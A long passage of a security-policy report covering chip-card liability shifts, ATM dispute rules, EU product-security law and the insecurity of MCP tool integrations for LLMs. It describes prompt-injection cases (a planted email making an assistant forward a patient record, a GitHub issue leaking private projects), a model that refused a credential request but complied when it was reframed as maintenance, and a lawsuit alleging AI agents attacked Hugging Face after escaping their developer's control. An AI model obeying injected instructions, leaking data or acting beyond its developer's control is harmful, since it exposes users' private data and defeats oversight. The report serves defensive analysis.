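A magnetic stripe gives a shop's terminal the same data at every payment, so a criminal who copies the data once can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copied code is useless for later ones. Counterfeit cards accounted for 37 percent of US credit card fraud, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2016).

Merchants had little reason to buy terminals that read chips. As the U.S. Treasury's *Navigating the EMV Liability Shift* explains, they did not routinely pay for fraud that occurred through no fault of their own. They would have paid for the terminals, while the banks that issued the cards would have gained most of the benefit.

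The networks changed this with a liability shift, a rule that moves the cost of fraud to the party that failed to adopt the safer technology. Under the rule in Visa's *EMV Liability Shift*, a merchant generally pays for a counterfeit purchase if the card has a chip but the terminal reads only stripes. The bank pays if it has not issued a chip card. EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* says that the shift was not a mandate, so merchants could keep their old terminals and accept the risk. Ofcom's ban on leasing Global Titles and the US email directive BOD 18-01, by contrast, were mandatory.

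In the threshold model, the shift added a penalty for staying with the old system, but the penalty varied from shop to shop. A new terminal cost around $1,000, so if it lasted five years, it paid for itself only where it prevented more than $200 of counterfeit fraud a year. An electronics store could lose that much on one purchase, while a café might never lose that much. The penalty also grew slowly. A Visa executive said in American Banker's *Oct. 1 Is Just the Start of EMV's 'Next Campaign'* that merchants would not face many charges at first, because they were liable only when the card had a chip.

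Visa (2016) found that 36 percent of US storefronts accepted chip cards in September 2016, and that the number of merchants accepting them had risen by 312 percent in a year. If the total number of storefronts barely changed, about 9 percent had accepted chips a year earlier, and stripe-only storefronts had a half-life of about two years, compared with three to six for exposed Telnet servers. According to the consumer finance blog Doctor of Credit, 14 percent of US payment terminals could read chips in 2013. That figure is higher than 9 percent probably because many shops owned a suitable terminal before they activated its chip reader.

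At merchants that had finished upgrading, losses from counterfeit cards were 54 percent lower in June 2016 than a year earlier. The national decline was probably smaller, because criminals could switch to shops that still used the magnetic stripe.

These figures don't show how much of the change liability caused. Visa had published its plan in 2011, and the number of its chip cards in the United States more than doubled in the year after the shift, so merchants had other reasons to upgrade. Fuel pumps would be a useful comparison because their liability shift came later, but they differ in how hard they are to convert.

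The networks originally gave fuel stations until October 2017, two years longer than shops, then postponed the date to October 2020 and again to April 2021. Shops got no extension. FinTech Futures' *Visa Sticking to October EMV Liability Shift* (2015) reports that Visa refused when merchant groups asked for more time that year. Fitting a new card reader to a pump costs more than replacing a terminal on a counter. The networks therefore delayed the penalty where equipment was hardest to replace, which is also where insecure equipment tends to last longest.

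### Where the fraud went, and when the stripe will end

A chip protects a purchase only if a terminal reads it, so it does not stop a criminal from typing a stolen card number into a website. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives soon after the American shift, a speaker said that in-store counterfeit fraud had fallen by 56 percent in the United Kingdom after chip cards arrived, while online fraud had risen by 64 percent. These percentages do not show whether total fraud rose or fell, because they have different starting points. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so some of the increase in online fraud would have happened without chip cards.

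The UK and much of Europe shifted liability in 2005. The table compares that shift with Mastercard's published plan to retire the magnetic stripe, using regional dates from FinTech Futures' *Mastercard confirms timescale for phasing out magnetic stripe*.

| Event | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Liability shift in shops | 2005 | 2015 |
| Stripe becomes optional on new Mastercard cards | 2024 | 2027 |
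| New Mastercard cards stop carrying a stripe | 2029 | 2029 |
| No Mastercard card has a stripe | 2033 | 2033 |

Europe shifted liability ten years before the United States, but the stripe will become optional there only three years earlier. European banks kept putting stripes on cards partly so customers could pay in countries without chip terminals, especially the United States. Mobile operators similarly keep SS7 for travelers. Mastercard was the first network to announce an end date, so stripes on other networks' cards may last beyond 2033.

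The card networks also had two advantages that are rare elsewhere. First, they could reassign losses without a new law, because banks and merchants had to accept the networks' rules to handle their cards. Second, each fraudulent payment had an exact amount, and the networks could tell whether the card and the terminal supported chips. A victim of SS7 tracking has no monetary figure for the harm and no record of which operator let the message through.

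### Who had to prove a disputed cash withdrawal?

Liability depends on who has the burden of proof, as disputes over cash machine withdrawals showed before chip cards. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Anderson compared how American and British banks treated customers who disputed a withdrawal. In the United States, the Federal Reserve required the bank to refund the money unless it could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks denied that their systems could be wrong, and told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have used the card. Some banks took customers who kept complaining to court for deception, according to The Independent's *Lax banks blamed for vanishing cash*.

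Anderson and Moore report in *The Economics of Information Security* that British banks spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud, even though this arrangement should have saved them money. They attribute this to moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the cost. British bank employees knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became careless.

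Denying every complaint also kept the banks from learning about fraud. When employees stole cards and PINs, the withdrawals usually appeared at machines near the customer's home, which the banks treated as evidence of the customer's negligence. In June 1992, a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million daily cash machine transactions. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, the estimate rose to one in 34,000, and Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000. At that rate, someone who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have about a one in four chance of a problem.

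The American rule encouraged some false claims, but these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. Anderson credits the rule with promoting cryptography and video cameras.

The comparison is suggestive, but it covers two banking systems that differed in other ways, and Anderson was advising customers who were suing British banks. Liability also did not make American banks adopt every recommended protection. At least 1,000 of them processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 processing centers had installed the security modules the card networks recommended for protecting PINs.

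### Why victims of the older patterns rarely recovered their losses

Telephone companies bore the cost of blue box fraud themselves, but weaknesses in email, Telnet and SS7 mostly harmed people who had no practical claim against the party that could have prevented the harm.

The pharmacy that pays a forged invoice has no one it can easily sue, because the forger has disappeared and the real wholesaler never promised the pharmacy that it would publish a DMARC policy. A website knocked offline by hijacked cameras would have to sue either thousands of camera owners, each responsible for a tiny part of the traffic, or a manufacturer from which it bought nothing. People tracked through SS7 usually do not know about it, and those who find out still have to discover which operator supplied the Global Title.

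A victim without a contract usually has to sue for negligence, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses on that basis. A contract may not help either, because software licenses commonly exclude liability. Anderson and Moore wrote in 2006 that software vendors had passed most of the risk to others. They also cited the legal principle that liability should rest with the party best able to manage the risk, which in these cases was seldom the victim.

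### Three laws that reach insecure products

The UK began with factory passwords, the weakness that Mirai exploited. Since 29 April 2024, it has required manufacturers of consumer devices that connect to a network to give each device its own password or let the user choose one. The rule would stop Mirai's list of factory passwords from working on a new camera, but it does not ban Telnet.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is broader, covering most hardware and software that businesses supply commercially in the EU and that connects to other devices or networks. Products must have secure default settings, protection against unauthorized access, and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Manufacturers must generally provide security updates for at least five years. The maximum fine for breaching the main duties is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide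 turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A fuller report is due within 72 hours. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a position to simplify cyber reporting, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the changes are not yet law.

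Fines go to governments, so they do not compensate victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is meant to do that, for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. A missing security update can count as a defect. The directive also lets a court presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Like the American cash machine rule, this presumption helps people who cannot inspect the system.

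| | UK password rule | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 29 April 2024 | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for main duties | 9 December 2026 |
| Open-source authors | Not covered unless they sell devices | Exempt if they do not make money from the software; lighter duties for supporting organizations | Exempt outside commercial activity |
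| Hosted services | Not covered on their own | Covered if a product needs them and its manufacturer is responsible for them | Software covered even when people use it online |
| Existing installations | Devices already in homes unaffected | Main duties apply only after a substantial modification; reporting applies to older products too | Older products stay under the previous law |

The Cyber Resilience Act exempts existing products, so it does not require changes to those already installed. Cisco's exemption for devices that already use Telnet has the same effect. But the Act's exemption does not let a manufacturer keep selling an old design, because the Act applies to each individual unit. A camera that goes on sale in 2028 must comply even if the model dates from 2020.

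The Product Liability Directive also defines damage narrowly. Only individuals can claim compensation, for harm such as injury, damaged property or the loss of personal data files. A company that loses a customer database to an attacker must rely on its contracts or other law.

### Who would pay when an LLM tool integration fails?

Suppose the pharmacy buys a desktop assistant that reads patients' emails and looks up their records. The assistant uses a language model hosted by another company and reaches the records through a free MCP server that a volunteer wrote and published. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards a patient's record to a stranger.

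The volunteer has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, which does not cover software that its author makes no money from. A company that gave away the same server to attract customers to its paid service would probably be covered, since the Act counts this as commercial activity.

The organization that maintains MCP's official code is probably what the Act calls an open-source software steward, meaning one that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities, but authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules. The Act therefore gives a steward little financial reason to change an insecure protocol, even if critics are right that MCP itself is to blame when attackers use it to run commands.

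If the model provider also made the desktop application, the model would be part of the product, because the application cannot work without it. If the provider only sells other developers access to the model, the model is a cloud service that the application maker is not responsible for designing, and other EU rules on network security may apply instead.

Most of the duty falls on the company that sells the assistant. It must take care when choosing components, including free ones, and fix any vulnerabilities it finds in them. It must also report each flaw to the component's maintainer and share any fix it writes. The company can best decide which servers the assistant may use and what the assistant may do without asking.

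The pharmacy only uses the product, so it is not a manufacturer. It is still responsible to the patient under data protection law, and would then have to recover its costs from the seller. Its ability to do so would depend largely on the contract, which the seller probably wrote. If the pharmacy had built the assistant only for its own use, it would have no seller to recover costs from.

The Act also covers missing authentication more clearly than prompt injection. A server that accepts requests without credentials plainly conflicts with the required protection against unauthorized access, and the fix is well known. Prompt injection is a known vulnerability with no complete fix, so a strict reading of the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could keep many assistants off the market. But the Act ties its requirements to a product's risks, so authorities may accept an assistant that has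 few permissions and asks before taking dangerous actions. The card networks did not face this problem, because chips were already available when they shifted liability.

The exemption for existing products may protect tool integrations for a shorter time than it protects hardware, because software for AI assistants often gets new features, while a camera may never get one. A new feature that changes a product's purpose or increases its risk can count as a substantial modification, which brings the whole product under the rules. Security fixes usually do not count, so a seller might freeze an old version and ship only those to keep the exemption.

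### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that outsiders should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is the economists' argument about externalities applied to AI agents.

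California alleges in its complaint against OpenAI that about 700 of the company's AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

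California is suing under a law against unfair business practices and under public nuisance, a doctrine about interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither requires the state to have a contract with OpenAI. California wants restitution, the surrender of related profits, $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, and court orders to end the alleged practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every user whom OpenAI allegedly misled could produce a far larger sum. Either way, the court orders might matter more than the money.

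No court has yet ruled on these claims, and even a complete victory for California would leave most questions about tool integrations open. The case concerns agents that OpenAI was testing itself, so it will not settle who is liable when a customer's assistant follows instructions in a planted email or a volunteer's server lacks a password. Nor will it settle how to divide responsibility among a protocol's maintainer, a server's author and the company that deploys the assistant. A ruling by the trial court would not bind other courts, although other states could copy the nuisance argument if it succeeds.

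### Would liability discourage open and small developers?

Volunteers might stop publishing useful code if liability for a stranger's loss could bankrupt them. The EU's exemptions largely address this concern. But much of the code that connects models to tools is free, so the law applies only to the companies that build it into products. Those companies may send overworked maintainers more reports and demands. The duty to share fixes could offset this, and a fix from a company that depends on the code may be more useful than another automated report.

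Liability could also make companies less open about their flaws. British banks had a strong incentive to deny errors. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state and OpenAI are disputing how much information the company has handed over. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this problem by providing that a notification does not in itself increase the reporter's liability, but the notification may still help a victim learn whom to sue.

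Small businesses worry mainly about the fixed cost. At the House hearing, small retailers' concerns included the price of terminals and the time needed to train staff. Yet more than three-quarters of the US locations that accepted chip cards in September 2016 were small or medium-sized businesses, according to Visa. Many could therefore adapt, but most shops are small, so they may still have adapted more slowly than large chains. The EU tells authorities to consider a company's size when setting fines, and it exempts the smallest manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, though they must still meet the main security requirements.

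Insurance can spread the cost of occasional failures, but Anderson and Moore warn that software failures are not independent. One flaw in a common program can harm thousands of companies on the same day, which makes insurers reluctant to cover it. They doubt that even Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made vendors responsible for all software risks. A widely used MCP component would create the same problem. The card networks avoided it by limiting the merchant's liability to particular counterfeit transactions. A similar rule for tool integrations could make a seller pay for losses that occur through a server requiring no credentials, and leave losses from prompt injection to be allocated by contract until a reliable defense exists.

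## Which LLM tool integrations are insecure, and how many are deployed?

By May 2026, internet scans had found more than 21,000 MCP servers that answered anyone who connected, although many were probably tests or demonstrations. An unknown number of AI assistants can be made to obey instructions planted in the text they read, a different flaw that these scans cannot detect. MCP's maintainers have published five versions of the protocol in under two years. Each version after the first has improved access control, but none has made it compulsory.

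### How an application finds and calls a tool

In the earlier example of an assistant that adds a meeting to a calendar, the application contains an MCP client, the component that communicates with the calendar server. Cruz, in *It's 2 AM*, an article for the security company Bitsight, describes how the two communicate. In the first four revisions, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The client sends an "initialize" message that names a version of the protocol. The server replies with a version and the features it offers.
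2. The client requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, such as a title, date and hour.
3. Once the model has produced a request for one of the tools, the client sends it to the server, which makes the calendar entry and returns a result.

The fifth revision, of 28 July 2026, removed the opening exchange, which engineers call a handshake. Each request now includes its own version number, so any copy of a server can handle any request, and a large service can spread its traffic over many machines.

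A local server is a program that the application starts on the user's computer, where other machines normally cannot reach it. A remote server has a web address, so a stranger may be able to send it the same messages the client sends.

Anthropic originally designed MCP to connect Claude's desktop application to local files and simple tools, according to *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025). On a personal computer, a server could reasonably trust the application that started it. This assumption failed when developers put servers on the internet, much as SS7's did when new companies joined the telephone network. Samuel Colvin, a volunteer who helps maintain MCP's Python software, told Olvera that "we could have been more deliberate about designing an authentication system".

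### Three insecure patterns

Pattern A is an open server, which anyone who can reach it can use without credentials. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found one that a company had meant for internal use. It let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. A database password doesn't protect the data if the server stores the password and uses it for every caller. The server's owner can fix this without anyone else's help by requiring credentials, as with open MongoDB databases.

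Pattern B is a weak design that stays in use because existing clients or servers depend on it. Examples are optional authorization, support for old revisions, and long-lived keys. A long-lived key is a fixed string that works until somebody cancels it, and developers typically copy it into a configuration file. If the key gives access to a whole account, anyone who copies it gets the same access. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that a scanner looking for open MCP servers also searched for assistants' configuration files and credentials.

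Pattern C is an agent that reads text from outsiders and can also access private data and take actions. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a May 2025 demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs planted instructions in an issue, a public note about a software project, on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent that read the issue through GitHub's MCP server then revealed information about the user's private projects. Like the mailbox assistant in Schneier's example, the agent had valid credentials, so stronger authentication would not have prevented the leak.

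One integration can combine these patterns. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers that require no login and pass each request to a language model with control of the machine. One of these models refused a direct request for credentials but complied when the researchers described the request as routine maintenance. Requiring a login would keep strangers out, but a document that the model reads for a legitimate user could still mislead it.

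### What the five revisions changed

Since March 2025, MCP's authorization rules have used OAuth, a common way to give applications limited access to accounts. After a user logs in and approves an application's request, the application receives a token to present to the server. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an MCP token covers one client, one server and the permissions the user approved.

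| Revision | Main changes in authorization | What stayed optional or in use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authorization requirements | All access control |
| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Authorization itself |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must specify which server a token is for | Authorization itself |
| 25 November 2025 | Clients can request permissions in stages and have a new way to identify themselves | Authorization itself; the old way for clients to register |
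| 28 July 2026 | Clients must keep credentials for different login services separate; the old registration method is deprecated | Authorization itself; the old method until its removal |

According to its March change list, the Model Context Protocol (2025) also replaced its first method of connecting to remote servers and added labels that distinguish read-only tools from tools that can destroy data. Clients can use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but not to verify who is calling a tool.

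The Model Context Protocol (2025) change list for June requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token, to prevent a malicious server from obtaining a token meant for another server and using it there. The Model Context Protocol (2025) change list for November lets a client start with few permissions and request more when a task needs them, so a stolen token may give access to less.

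The July 2026 revision addresses attacks in which a client confuses one login service with another. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026), an MCP core maintainer, writes that a mandatory identity check closes this entire class of attack. The rule in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* is weaker, because clients must check the login service's identifier if they receive one, but the service only "should" send it. The maintainers expect a later revision to have clients reject replies without an identifier.

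Server owners can still leave out authorization. The November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) calls it "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", and WorkOS, a company that sells login software, reports that it remains optional in the July 2026 revision. Some servers don't need a login, and Cruz found several that only provided public documentation. But because authorization is optional, a developer can also forget to add it when turning a demonstration into a public service.

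### How long deprecated features must remain

The July 2026 revision also introduced a minimum of twelve months between a feature's deprecation and its removal. McCaffrey explains that large companies need to know their software will not suddenly stop working. Under this rule, insecure features also remain for at least twelve months after they are deprecated.

One example is the old registration method, which lets a client register itself automatically with a login service. This is convenient when many different applications use the same server. Bucknall and colleagues cite a flaw rate of 96.6 percent from Zhou and colleagues' tests of 119 servers. All of those servers supported this method, so the rate does not apply to the many OAuth servers that don't support it. Under the twelve-month rule, the method cannot be removed from the specification before July 2027.

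Under Model Context Protocol's *feature lifecycle* policy, the maintainers can shorten the period before a feature's removal to 90 days if it poses an active security risk. There must be either a published warning or a known attack, and no way to mitigate the flaw while keeping the feature. The maintainers can also keep a feature for much longer than a year, because removal requires a separate decision.

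The rules for removing the first remote connection method are less clear. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives users a year to stop using it, but the project's list of deprecated features (Model Context Protocol, 2026) allows removal three months after the policy becomes final. That list shows no removals so far.

Removing a feature from the MCP specification affects only the new revision. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* that the specification sets no date for retiring older revisions. A server can therefore keep offering a removed feature under an old revision as long as clients accept it.

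MCP's maintainers cannot order anyone to upgrade, either. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, whose other founders included OpenAI and Google. Bucknall and colleagues object that a small number of people and companies control MCP's development. These people can change the standard and the official software, but they do not control other people's servers the way AT&T controlled its own exchanges.

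### What the scans found

The published scans differ in how they find servers and what they count as insecure. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes an early search by the security company Knostic. Knostic used more than 100 filters on Shodan, the search engine for connected devices, then requested tool lists from a sample of the results without running any tools. Trend Micro's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* compares two scans by the same team. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, combined eleven sources, including software directories and internet scans, and tested the servers directly.

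| Source | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Not given | Shodan filters, then a manual check of a sample | 1,862 servers; all 119 checked were open |
| Trend Micro | July 2025 and a few months later | Two scans for servers without authentication or encryption | 492, then 1,467 |
| Cruz | About a year after MCP's launch | Handshakes with likely web addresses | About 1,000 open servers |
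| Censys | 28 April and 6 May 2026 | Internet-wide scan that requested lists of tools and data | 12,520 services, then over 21,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | Candidates from two search engines, then handshakes | 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 were open |
| Padilla | July 2026 | Eleven sources, then handshakes and tests | 640 confirmed servers; 91.8% of 414 tested lacked OAuth |

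Knostic's finding that every server it checked was open is weak evidence about MCP servers in general, because it searched for servers that answered a handshake without credentials and would have missed many that required a login. Zhou and colleagues included servers with authentication, so their finding that 41 percent were open is more informative. They also checked 100 of the 7,973 servers by hand and found that only one was not an MCP server.

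A server without OAuth may still require a key, so Padilla's 91.8 percent does not mean that nearly all servers were open. Zhou and colleagues found that 30 percent of the servers they studied used OAuth, 29 percent used fixed tokens or keys, and 41 percent required no credentials.

An open server isn't necessarily dangerous. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. Censys requested only tool descriptions, so it could not tell whether the tools worked. It also found at least one server that was probably a decoy.

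Wiz also called some read-only tools. About 70 percent of the exposed servers gave their full tool list to an anonymous caller, about 42 percent returned real data, and about 10 percent exposed a sensitive system. One returned a named person's retirement account balance. If the 10 percent figure held for Censys' 21,000 servers, about 2,100 would expose a sensitive system. This estimate is rough because the two companies examined different sets of servers.

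Wiz also found MCP in 80 percent of the cloud environments in its data. About one in six of those, or about 13 percent of all the environments, exposed at least one server. The share of servers that are exposed may be much lower, because an organization with hundreds of well-protected servers and one forgotten, exposed test server still counts toward the 13 percent.

### Why a rising count need not mean more servers

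Censys' count of MCP servers rose by 68 percent in the eight days to 6 May 2026, but much of the increase was probably servers that already existed. Censys had begun looking for MCP servers only on 24 April, and it expected its count to change as its scanners found more of them.

Counting services also exaggerates the number of independent installations. The 12,520 services that Censys first counted ran on 8,758 internet addresses, one of which had 177 services. About 43 percent of the services offered exactly the same tools as at least one other service, which suggests that many were copies of the same software.

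Another difficulty is that servers often disappear. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one run, and 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later. Wang and colleagues found that servers listed in MCP's official registry disappeared more slowly, perhaps because Padilla's sources included more short-lived experiments. Of 626 registry servers that returned their protocol version without credentials in October 2026, 86 no longer did so a month later, and 46 of those 86 shared one failed host. In both studies, a server that disappeared may have added a login, moved to another address or shut down, so these losses don't show how many servers were repaired.

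Deployment can also rise while the number of exposed servers scans find falls, because scans miss servers that run locally or on private networks. Anthropic is testing a feature that connects Claude to servers inside a private network without giving them a public address. If many companies adopt it, they could run more MCP servers while exposing fewer to the internet.

The official registry gives better evidence of growth. In August 2026, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 17,190 servers with a public code repository, 79.4 percent of the total, which implies about 21,650 servers. By 24 October, Wang and colleagues found 49,562 entries. In their sample, 581 of the 991 entries with a known history had first appeared after late August, which is consistent with the registry more than doubling in two months. But a listed server may have no users. In August, the median server's code had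 one "star", a mark of interest from a GitHub user, and 7,156 servers had none.

### Why Censys and Wiz found different revisions

Censys reports that most exposed servers use the March 2025 revision, while Wiz reports that nearly all use the original from 2024. The difference probably comes from the handshake, in which the Model Context Protocol (2025) requires a server to reply with the version the client requests if it supports that version. A scanner that requests an old revision will therefore record that revision even for a server that supports all revisions.

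The November 2026 scan by Wang and colleagues provides a test of whether most servers supported only the original version. The scan requested the November 2025 version, the newest that the handshake can select, so servers that supported only the original should have replied with it.

| Version in the server's reply | Censys, April 2026 | Wang and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 8.3% | 3% |
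| March 2025 | 89.4% | 20% |
| June 2025 | 1.0% | 12% |
| November 2025 | 0.7% | 65% |

Of the 523 servers that completed the handshake, 338 replied with the requested version and only 17 with the original, so it is doubtful that nearly all MCP servers were still on the original version. Censys' results could also reflect the version its scanner requested, if that was the March 2025 version, which Censys mistakenly describes as the latest at the time. Cruz's published test message requests the original version, so at least one security company has used a scanner that would make servers supporting newer versions appear to use the original.

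This explanation is probable, but neither Censys nor Wiz states which version it requested. Wang and colleagues studied registered servers several months later, and exposed servers may be older than registered ones. Requesting two different versions from the same servers would settle the question.

Wiz's finding that many servers are open does not depend on this, because Wiz used them without credentials. Its explanation that the servers predate MCP's authorization framework is weaker, because a server can support the newest revision and still require no login. In November 2026, at least 108 of the 149 servers that had revealed support for the July revision to Wang and colleagues also returned their tool lists without credentials. The share among all servers that support the July revision may be lower, because the 149 exclude servers that blocked the first request.

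### How far the newest revision has spread

Scanners that rely on the handshake cannot detect the July 2026 revision. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions* explains that a server answers a handshake for that revision by offering an older one. Wang and colleagues therefore sent each of 1,000 randomly chosen remote servers from the registry one request in the new form and one in the old.

| Response without credentials | 24 October 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
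|---|---|---|
| Old form only | 499 | 400 |
| Both forms | 98 | 123 |
| New form only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable or unclear | 82 | 176 |

Among servers that revealed what they supported, the share supporting only the old form fell from 79.7 to 72.9 percent. Part of this fall came from the failed host, which removed 46 such servers from the count. Allowing for the many servers that share an operator, Wang and colleagues put the plausible range for November at 59 to 82 percent. An earlier study in August found that only 3 of 188 servers supported the new form, but it used a different sample and method.

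Of the 422 servers that appeared to support only the old form in October and still revealed their version in November, 27 (6.4 percent) had added the new form by November. Sixteen of the 27 were under a single domain. Those 16 and one other had required a login for the new form in October, so they may have supported it already. Among the 386 servers that had not blocked the October test, 10 (2.6 percent) had added the new form.

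None of the 27 dropped the old form, and 95 percent of the servers that revealed their version in November still accepted it. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) shows why owners keep it. A client that supports only one form cannot connect to a server that supports only the other, but the connection works if either side supports both. Some official software kits support both by default, so an upgrade can add the new form without removing the old one.

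The new form was mainly meant to make large services easier to run, so a server that still uses the old form is not necessarily insecure. These figures show how quickly owners adopt a new revision, which helps in judging how quickly they might adopt a security change. The new revision had been out for less than four months, and adoption may not continue at its early pace.

### The dispute over local commands

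In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported what it considered a serious flaw in MCP's software development kits, the ready-made code that developers use to build clients and servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, the disputed behavior occurs when an application starts a local server. The application runs a command on the user's computer, and the kits do not check whether the command is safe.

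OX Security argued that this default exposed every product built with the kits, because some developers let outsiders influence the command. It confirmed that it could run commands on six live platforms with paying customers, and its research led to at least ten vulnerability reports rated high or critical. It estimated that up to 200,000 servers were at risk, but this is not a count of servers it found open to attack. OX Security wanted the kits to accept only approved commands or commands declared in advance, which could have protected many products with one change.

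Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behavior "expected". The feature exists to start local programs, and developers need to start many different ones. A software developer who commented on the article argued that restrictions could break legitimate servers and would not stop someone who had persuaded a user to install a malicious server, because the harmful code could be in the server itself.

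Both sides are partly right. A list of approved commands would do little against a malicious server that a user had chosen to install, but it could help where an application lets a stranger's input reach the command. Individual products can add this protection, and some have released patches, but this approach depends on each new developer knowing about the danger. The permissive default is an example of pattern B because it remains partly to keep existing local servers working. Some of the attacks also involved pattern C, since they began with prompt injection in coding tools.

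### Is MCP already infrastructure?

*A2ABreak* (2026) explains that MCP saves developers from writing a separate connection for every combination of application and tool. Connecting ten applications to 100 tools could require 1,000 custom connections. With MCP, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of 110 components. This gives developers a strong reason to adopt MCP and makes it hard to abandon.

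Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's launch. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. As with Log4j, automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, so download counts are better evidence of rapid growth than of the number of users.

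Evidence of actual use is stronger. Claude's directory lists more than 950 MCP servers, which millions of people use every day. Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, reports that agents make nearly 20 percent of its monthly interactive queries, and attributes this to MCP. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have built support for MCP into their cloud services. These companies' statements accompanied the July release and are partly advertising, but Wiz found MCP in 80 percent of cloud environments, which also suggests wide adoption.

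MCP is therefore already infrastructure for the large platforms and many of their customers, because suddenly removing it would disrupt daily work. Most entries in the registry are far less important. Claude's directory has 950 servers, while the registry has almost 50,000 entries, which suggests that a small share of servers may account for much of the use.

Hosting is also concentrated. Amazon's networks hosted 22 percent of the services in Censys' April data, and eight networks hosted about half. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, studied 179 remote servers from two registries and found that hosting platforms' authentication protected most of them. A platform that requires a login by default can secure many open servers at once, which no single authority could do for Telnet or SS7.

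### Integrations that do not use MCP

Many LLM applications call other software without MCP. For example, a developer can write code that sends the model's requests directly to a company's API. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an analysis of 116 official MCP servers in which 89 percent relied at least partly on an existing web API. An application could often get the same data and take the same actions through that API, so shutting down the MCP server would not necessarily end its access.

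Other protocols connect agents to one another. IBM released the Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, and Google released Agent2Agent a month later. If one agent reads a malicious email and passes its contents to a second agent with more permissions, the second agent may carry out the attacker's instructions.

No comparable scan counts these connections or the agents in pattern C, whether or not those agents use MCP. To identify such an agent, a researcher would have to know what it reads, which private data it can access and what it can do without approval. Millions of people already use Claude's connectors every day, so agents with this flaw could easily outnumber the open servers that scanners have found.

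## Is there a secure design for LLM tool integrations to move to?

Developers already have a secure replacement for tool servers that require no credentials. They have a secure design against prompt injection only where the assistant can decide its steps before it reads anything an outsider wrote. An assistant that chooses its next step based on what it reads has only partial protection. A forecast has to treat these cases separately, because owners can't start migrating until a secure replacement exists.

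### Replacing missing credentials

Three ordinary measures would secure the open calendar server from the earlier example: OAuth, narrow permissions and short-lived tokens. Narrow permissions let a token add calendar entries but not delete them. A stolen short-lived token soon expires, unlike a stolen long-lived key.

None of these measures prevents prompt injection, but narrow permissions limit the damage, since an assistant that can only read a calendar can't forward email.

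### Why a language model has no parameterized query

A parameterized query prevents SQL injection because the database parses the command before it uses the value:

result = run(parse(command), value)

A language model has no separate parsing stage. It computes how probable each possible next token is from everything in its input at once:

next-token probabilities = model(instructions + request + email)

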